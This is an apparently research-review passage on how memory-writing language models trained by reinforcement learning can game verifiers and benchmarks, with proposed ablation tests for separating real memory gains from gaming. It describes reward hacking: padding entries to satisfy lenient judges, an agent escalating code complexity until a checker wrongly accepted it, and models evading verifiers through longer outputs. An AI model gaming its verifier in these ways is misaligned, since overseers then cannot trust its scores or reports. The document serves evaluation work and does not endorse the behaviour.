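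Models from the same family may be especially likely to share such blind spots, and in *Mem-α* both the writer and the judge are Qwen3 models. Using a different model may not avoid the problem, since in the regrading test by Asadolahi and colleagues, the second model made mistakes similar to the first one's.

### Training against a verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against such a judge. The models answered medical and science questions, and a verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger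 GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Both verifiers mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was only roughly on topic. A memory writer could exploit all three mistakes. If Ana says she is allergic to penicillin and carries an adrenaline injector, an entry that mentions only the allergy might get full credit for coverage.

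The error rates in *TRUSTMEM* also come from GPT-4o-mini's judgements. The paper doesn't name GPT-4o-mini as the verifier used in training, so the memory writer may have had no chance to learn its weaknesses, but GPT-4o-mini can still overlook errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested it on answers from an untrained model, 10.3% of its judgements in medicine and 19.8% in science gave credit that most of the panel would have refused.

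A stronger verifier doesn't help if the criteria leave something out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something. The coverage check in *TRUSTMEM* creates a similar incentive to add text, though the faithfulness check and the efficiency term counteract it.

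Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan found the same pattern in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), where they could compute the true reward exactly. They trained models against several deliberately weakened verifiers, and the lenient ones led to padding. One lenient verifier's reward ended at 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

Other exploits are harder to foresee. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to put increasingly complex code into its write commands until the language model checking the commands wrongly accepted them. Adding a check on style stopped this.

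Designers can look for likely exploits before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a pattern only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. In that paper, only 19 of 174,760 responses from the untrained model fell into any of 14 known families of exploit. The designer of a memory writer could sample entries from the untrained model, count the unsupported ones and see how many the verifier accepts. Before training, entries that overstate a connection between two facts are probably much more common than entries full of code.

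When a verifier flags an attempt, the designer can penalise it or leave it out of training. In experiments with models that learn to cheat on programming tests, penalties have generally worked better, because leaving out flagged attempts doesn't discourage related behaviour. Even an inaccurate verifier can help, but its false alarms penalise good work, so the model learns the task less well. Some models also seem to have learned to evade the verifier, for instance by writing longer responses.

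False alarms would teach a memory writer to leave out true facts, and omission is already the most common error. A more demanding check can produce more false alarms. When Liu and Zhao had verifiers confirm extra details that were all true, the verifiers rejected more valid entries.

### Faithful entries that are useless or out of date

An entry can be faithful to its source but still useless. For example, "Ana said good morning on Tuesday" may be true, but it will hardly ever help her. The verifier in *TRUSTMEM* has no separate check for irrelevant text, and CMI-Mem's information reward can also favour new but trivial details. It therefore makes sense to keep rewarding correct answers too, since they provide some evidence of what is useful.

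Outdated entries are a more serious gap. Suppose Ana says that she has moved to Lisbon, and the writer adds this without retrieving or changing the old entry about Porto. The update covers the new fact, preserves the old store and adds nothing false, so it can get a high score. The verifier doesn't receive the Porto entry. On *HaluMem*, the trained writer missed 48.64% of the required updates, which is consistent with this weakness, although it was the lowest share among the eight systems compared.

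The faithfulness check also accepts support from the earlier store, so the false entry about Ana commuting from Porto could count as supported. Liu and Zhao avoid this in their audit by going back to the conversation and not counting earlier memories as independent evidence. A verifier used during training could do the same, but it would have to search the history for each update.

### Links from entries to their source

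Linking each entry to its source passage lets the reader check the entry when a question depends on it. If someone asks about Ana's allergies, the reader can open the original session and see that "no allergies" is wrong. The verifiers in *Verifiable Memory*, by contrast, run only during training.

Memory systems differ in whether they keep such links. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Hindsight links each fact to its source and Supermemory keeps the source text, while Mastra keeps no record of the source after it rewrites its notes. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) warns that long-term memory without such links becomes evidence that nobody can audit.

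Opening the source for every question would lose much of the benefit of short notes. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a model answers from summaries if they contain the explicit answer and otherwise starts a slower search. This saves work, but a false summary with an explicit answer would never trigger the search. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) records what each stored conclusion depends on and consults that record later. In its main test, this was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer verification calls, if the writer had recorded the reasons.

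Writers often cite the source passages for their entries incompletely. Liu and Zhao compared entries with the passages the writer had cited, then with up to 12 more from the earlier history. The extra passages supported about 60% of the entries that the cited passages did not. A reader that checks entries only against the cited passages would therefore reject many valid memories. Between 17% and 21% of all entries remained unsupported even with the extra passages.

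Links also don't show whether a fact is current. The entry about Porto may link to a session where Ana said she lived there, but the reader needs the later session to know that she has moved.

If the reader can open the sources during training, an entry that gives the wrong city but links to the right passage can still lead to a correct answer, so the reward does less to train the writer to get the city right. The writer might also learn to link every entry to many passages, since the reward doesn't penalize extra links. To avoid this, a designer can compute the answer reward from the entries alone and let the reader open the sources only after training.

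## Tests that separate better memory from higher scores

Comparing a store's entries with their source shows whether they are accurate, but not why the score rose during training. To investigate that, a researcher can take the store written by a trained model, change one thing about how the system uses it, and measure how much the score changes. For comparison, a copy of the same model without that training writes a second store from the same conversations.

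The writer must not be trained on these conversations or given the test questions. *S3Mem* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets rules against such leaks. Its writer receives only the raw history. The component that selects evidence receives the question but no reference answers or feedback from a judge, and the component that arranges the evidence has no access to the reader's output. These rules suit S3Mem, whose writer is a frozen model following a prompt. A writer trained by reinforcement learning could satisfy them all and still word its entries to fit the kinds of question used in its training.

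### A gap for each test

Let S(M) be the share of test questions answered correctly from store M under the conditions used in training. Each test changes one condition and measures the difference between two scores.

| Change | Gap | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of question, Q′ | S(M) − S(M; Q′) | Large gap |
| Another retriever, T′ | S(M) − S(M; T′) | Large gap |
| Another reader, G′ | S(M) − S(M; G′) | Large gap |
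| Every entry reworded neutrally | S(M) − S(M reworded) | Large gap |
| Duplicates removed | S(M) − S(M without duplicates) | Large gap |
| No memory | S(M) − S(empty store) | Small gap |
| Another user's memory | S(M) − S(other user's store) | Small gap |

A single gap is hard to interpret, because harder questions or a weaker reader would lower the score of any store. The researcher therefore measures the same gap for the untrained writer. If M₁ is the trained writer's store, M₀ the untrained writer's, and S′ the score after the change, then

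$$[S(M_1)-S'(M_1)]-[S(M_0)-S'(M_0)]=[S(M_1)-S(M_0)]-[S'(M_1)-S'(M_0)]$$

The left side is the extra gap that came with training. The right side is how many points the trained writer's lead shrinks by, which is usually easier to read from a results table.

### New questions, retrievers and readers

For the question test, people or a different model write questions that the training instructions excluded, such as why Ana is nervous about her job or which restaurant would suit her. A memory writer that learned the patterns of its question generator should lose more of its score than the untrained writer does. A writer that specialised in facts and dates because the designer wanted those would also lose more. The two systems must also differ only in training, but those in CMI-Mem's transfer results differed in other ways too.

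Memory can transfer badly to new questions even when the model that writes it is not rewarded. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) mixed ordinary questions with ones that had false premises, invented entities or too little evidence. Two large language models used four existing methods to turn 200 training examples into advice for later questions. The score weighted correct answers to answerable questions at 0.7 and acceptable responses to unanswerable ones, such as a refusal or a request for clarification, at 0.3.

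On test questions from the KUQ dataset, memory a model built from KUQ's own training questions raised the score by an average of 1.5 points over no memory. Memory built by the other model raised it by 1.3 points, but memory built from a different dataset raised it by only 0.2. (These averages are calculated from the eight published results for each condition.) Building memory from different questions therefore removed nearly all of the benefit, even though there was no reward to game.

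To test whether a writer depends on a particular retriever, a researcher can replace BM25 with embedding retrieval, or the reverse. The best replacement reader is a model from another family that took no part in training. If the trained writer had learned a private convention, its score would fall sharply after the change, while an untrained writer's score would change little. But readers also differ in skill and caution. On part of EMemBench, a benchmark of memory for past events, Su and colleagues' system, S3Mem, scored 49.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the reader and 40.1 with Gemini 3 Flash, even though its writer was frozen. With GLM-5.1, it scored 49.6 again but lost its lead to another system, HippoRAG, which scored 53.0. Differences in reading skill also make MemBuilder's results with different readers harder to interpret.

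### Rewording entries and removing duplicates

In the rewording test, a language model that took no part in training rewrites every entry in the trained and untrained stores as a plain statement. It keeps names, dates and numbers but drops attached questions, odd tags and repeated keywords. For example, "Where does Ana live? Ana moved to Lisbon in May" becomes "Ana moved to Lisbon in May". If the trained store's score then falls by six points and the untrained store's by one, five points of the trained store's lead depended on wording.

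The rewriter may also have dropped facts, and a more detailed store has more facts to lose. A second model can check for this by listing the facts in each entry before and after rewriting. In *MemLife*, Xiong and colleagues reworded the questions instead, which avoids the problem because the store stays the same. A real dependence on wording isn't always a fault, since adding a question to a true entry can make it easier to find.

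To remove duplicates, the researcher groups entries that state the same fact and keeps the most complete entry in each group, adding any dates or other details found only in the others. The retriever then selects the top k entries from those that remain. Without the added details, useful repetition would look like gaming.

The overall score can hide the effect of duplicates. In the earlier example, the break-even point is when 31% of questions concern Ana's city. At that share, removing the extra paraphrases loses about as many points on those questions as it gains on the rest, so the overall score barely changes. Reporting separate scores for questions about duplicated facts and questions about other facts would show both changes.

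### Taking the memory away

If the reader was frozen during training, its score with an empty store is the same for both writers, so it can't explain the trained writer's lead. If the reader was trained too, some of the improvement may not come from what is in memory.

In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The agent retrieves lessons from past attempts and rewrites them to suit its current situation before acting.

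| Agent | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without memory | 76.4% | 66.1% |
| MemHarness, memory switched off for the test | 83.0% | 73.6% |
| MemHarness, memory on | 85.2% | 75.6% |

Without memory to consult, the agent kept 6.6 points of its 8.8-point improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning on ALFWorld, and 7.5 of 9.5 points on WebShop. Wu and colleagues conclude that practice in adapting memories improved the agent's own reasoning. The ALFWorld split is less certain because they report identical scores without memory for familiar and unfamiliar room layouts, so the comparison may mix two test sets.

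Removing memory after training can also exaggerate its value, because the model has learned to expect it. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compressed Memory*, demonstrate this with systems that store text as vectors, lists of numbers that a language model reads in place of the original words. They define three gaps:

$$D=S_{\text{intact}}-S_{\text{zero}},\qquad U=S_{\text{intact}}-S_{\text{without}},\qquad C=S_{\text{intact}}-S_{\text{constant}}$$

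S_intact is the model's score with normal memory, and S_zero is the same model's score with zeros in place of its memory. S_without is the score of a separate model trained without the memory, and S_constant is the score of one trained with the same input for every document. D measures dependence on memory, U the advantage of training with it, and C the benefit of the document's content.

On a task about generated stories, zeroing the memory made all nine systems tested perform worse. But four of them, with their memory intact, did worse than comparison models trained without memory. These four predicted the stories poorly, so the result may not apply to systems that do the task well.

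The constant input was surprisingly useful in a test on questions about scientific papers. Average F1 was 19.98 with document memory, 12.54 with the constant and 6.82 with zeros. Replacing the document memory with zeros therefore lowered F1 by 13.16 points, but the constant, which contained nothing about the paper in question, recovered 5.72 of them. The document's content accounted for the other 7.44.

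For a text store, the equivalent control is to give every user the same note. In the study by Tan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 49.5 on KUQ with a fixed hint written by people and 47.9 with the best of the four memory methods. But the hint lowered the score on the study's other main dataset.

### Using the wrong memory

Another control is to answer Ana's questions from João's store. If João's memories raise the score above that of an empty store, something other than facts about Ana is helping. An entry such as "Give dates as day and month" could raise exact-match scores for everyone.

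Oh and colleagues ran a similar test on 11,313 trivia questions with xRAG, a system that compresses a passage into a single vector. They kept the model fixed and gave it memory from the passage retrieved for the question, memory from another question's passage, or none.

| Memory | F1 | Output exactly matches an accepted answer | Output contains an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.38 | 1.31% | 57.01% |
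| Another question's passage | 24.78 | 5.11% | 56.45% |
| The question's own passage | 29.88 | 6.33% | 65.73% |

Memory of an unrelated passage accounted for about half of the F1 gain. It did not clearly change how often the output contained an accepted answer, so it may have made the answers shorter or better formatted without making more of them right. Memory of the question's own passage improved all three measures.

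A wrong memory can also mislead the reader, which makes the right one look more valuable than it is. In the study of scientific papers, replacing the relevant passages with other text from the same paper lowered F1 to 4.74, below the 6.82 with zeros. If João has also just moved house, the reader may give his city when asked for Ana's. Researchers should therefore report scores with both an empty store and João's store.

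Training can widen the gap between using the right memory and using a wrong one without improving the answers as much. Oh and colleagues trained the answering model while leaving the stored vectors unchanged, then tested it with the correct memory, another paper's memory, and a memory made by averaging the training documents' embeddings.

| Memory at test time | F1 before training | F1 after training |
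|---|---|---|
| Correct paper | 14.21 | 21.29 |
| Average of training documents | 12.23 | 10.30 |
| Another paper | 10.90 | 7.15 |

The score gap between answers that used the correct paper's memory and answers that used another paper's memory grew by 10.83 points, from 3.31 to 14.14. Only 7.08 of those points came from better answers with the correct memory, and the other 3.75 came from worse answers with the wrong one.

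### Altering a trained agent's files

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a memory writer trained by reinforcement learning, in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on shopping, software repair, online research and machine-learning tasks. The agent could save notes in ordinary files, which it needed because the system cleared its context during long tasks. The reward came from the task, and the files lasted only until the task ended.

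To test the memory files, Luo and colleagues stopped the agent just after its context was first cleared and continued the task from that point in three versions. One kept the memory files intact, one emptied them, and one replaced their contents with text of similar length from another task of the same type. Everything else stayed the same, including the agent's other files. Emptying the memory files lowered average success by 14.1 points, with the largest drop, 29.4 points, in shopping. Using text from another task lowered success by 11.5 points on average and by 16.7 points in online research.

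This is good evidence that the agent uses what it writes. It doesn't show that the notes are accurate, because an agent can also rely on a false note or on an abbreviation that only it understands. Most tests that remove or replace memory have the same limit. For example, a reader that answers "Porto" because the store contains Ana's old address depends completely on its memory, even though the address is out of date.

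Wu and colleagues come closer to testing whether an agent checks a memory before using it. *MemHarness* stores each lesson with the situation it came from. When they replaced that situation with one from a random memory, the share of lessons the agent rejected rose from 8.7% to 13.3% on ALFWorld and from 56.0% to 63.3% on WebShop. Success fell by about one point on ALFWorld and two on WebShop.

They also had a language model make small edits to the agent's current situation in 1,000 examples, so that the retrieved lesson no longer applied. On ALFWorld, the edits raised the share of lessons the agent rejected from 0.6% to 6.4%. The agent adapted the lesson in 56.3% of edited cases and left it unchanged in 37.3%, so it often missed the mismatch. This test checks whether a lesson fits the present situation, so a lesson that was false when the agent stored it could still pass.

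### Scoring faults that hide gaming

Some benchmarks accept an answer if the reference answer appears anywhere in the output. If Ana lives in Lisbon, "Porto or Lisbon" counts as correct, so a memory writer that keeps both addresses is not penalised. In *CMI-Mem*, Wang and colleagues replaced this rule on MemoryAgentBench with a language-model judge because the rule favours verbose outputs that happen to include the answer.

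An accident in the trivia test shows how large the effect can be. Oh and colleagues ran the same xRAG model without memory on the same questions, first one at a time and then four at a time. Running four at a time changed when the model stopped writing, and the average answer grew from 10.8 to 27.3 tokens. The share of outputs that contained an accepted answer rose from 51.6% to 57.0%, while the share that matched one exactly fell from 30.4% to 1.3%.

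A reader can also override the store with its own knowledge. Part of MemoryAgentBench plants facts that contradict what a model learned in training. If a text states that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the writer records this faithfully, a reader that answers "Canberra" gets the question wrong, which lowers the writer's score. In an ordinary benchmark, the reader's knowledge can instead hide a fact that the writer recorded wrongly. Wang and colleagues observed such overrides in their single-step questions. They left out the multi-step version because its planted facts were too easy to detect for the score to reflect memory quality. An empty-store test would identify questions that the reader can answer alone, but not every case where it ignores an entry.

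A score that rewards caution can hide a loss of correct answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Tan and colleagues found that memory raised the share of acceptable responses to unanswerable questions by an average of 11.3 points and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 2.1 points. The combined score still rose by 1.9 points. *HaluMem* similarly gave credit to an almost empty memory store. Reporting results separately for answerable and unanswerable questions would show when a gain on one accompanies a loss on the other.

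### An invented ten-point gain

As an invented example of how the tests could divide a gain, suppose training raises a writer's score from 70% to 80%. The reader, which was frozen during training, scores 12% with either an empty store or another user's store, whichever writer produced it. The ten-point gain therefore depends on having the right user's memory.

The researcher then makes four changes to both stores' test conditions, keeping each change in place when adding the next.

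| Conditions | Untrained writer | Trained writer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| Duplicates removed | 70% | 79% | 9 |
| Entries also reworded | 69% | 76% | 7 |
| Retriever and reader also replaced | 71% | 77% | 6 |
| Questions also of new kinds | 58% | 61% | 3 |

Three points of the lead remain after the researcher removes duplicates, rewords entries and replaces the retriever and reader, and these are the most likely to reflect better memory. Another four points disappear and probably reflect gaming, provided that the edits removed no facts and that the designer doesn't value entries worded to resemble likely questions.

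The remaining three points disappear only when the questions change, and they could reflect better memory or just a higher score. The trained writer may have recorded more true facts of the kind it was asked about, which is better memory for those questions. But if it left out Ana's worries and preferences to make room for those facts, the store also became less complete in other ways.

How the lead is divided depends on the order of the changes. If the researcher had changed the questions first, that step might have reduced the lead by five points instead of three, because some of the rewarded wording would no longer have matched. Measuring small shares of the lead also takes many questions. Suppose that 15% of 1,000 independent questions are answered correctly only from the trained store and 5% only from the untrained one. The 95% margin of error on the ten-point lead is then about 2.7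 points either way, so a one-point effect of duplicates could be noise. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 7,300 questions.

The remaining three-point gain doesn't guarantee a more accurate store either. The trained writer might have gained those points by storing nearly everything, and none of these changes would detect that without a count of unneeded entries. Suppose people also compare 200 entries from each store with the original conversations, and find 10 unsupported entries from the untrained writer and 18 from the trained one. The trained writer would then answer more questions correctly even though a larger share of its entries is unsupported.
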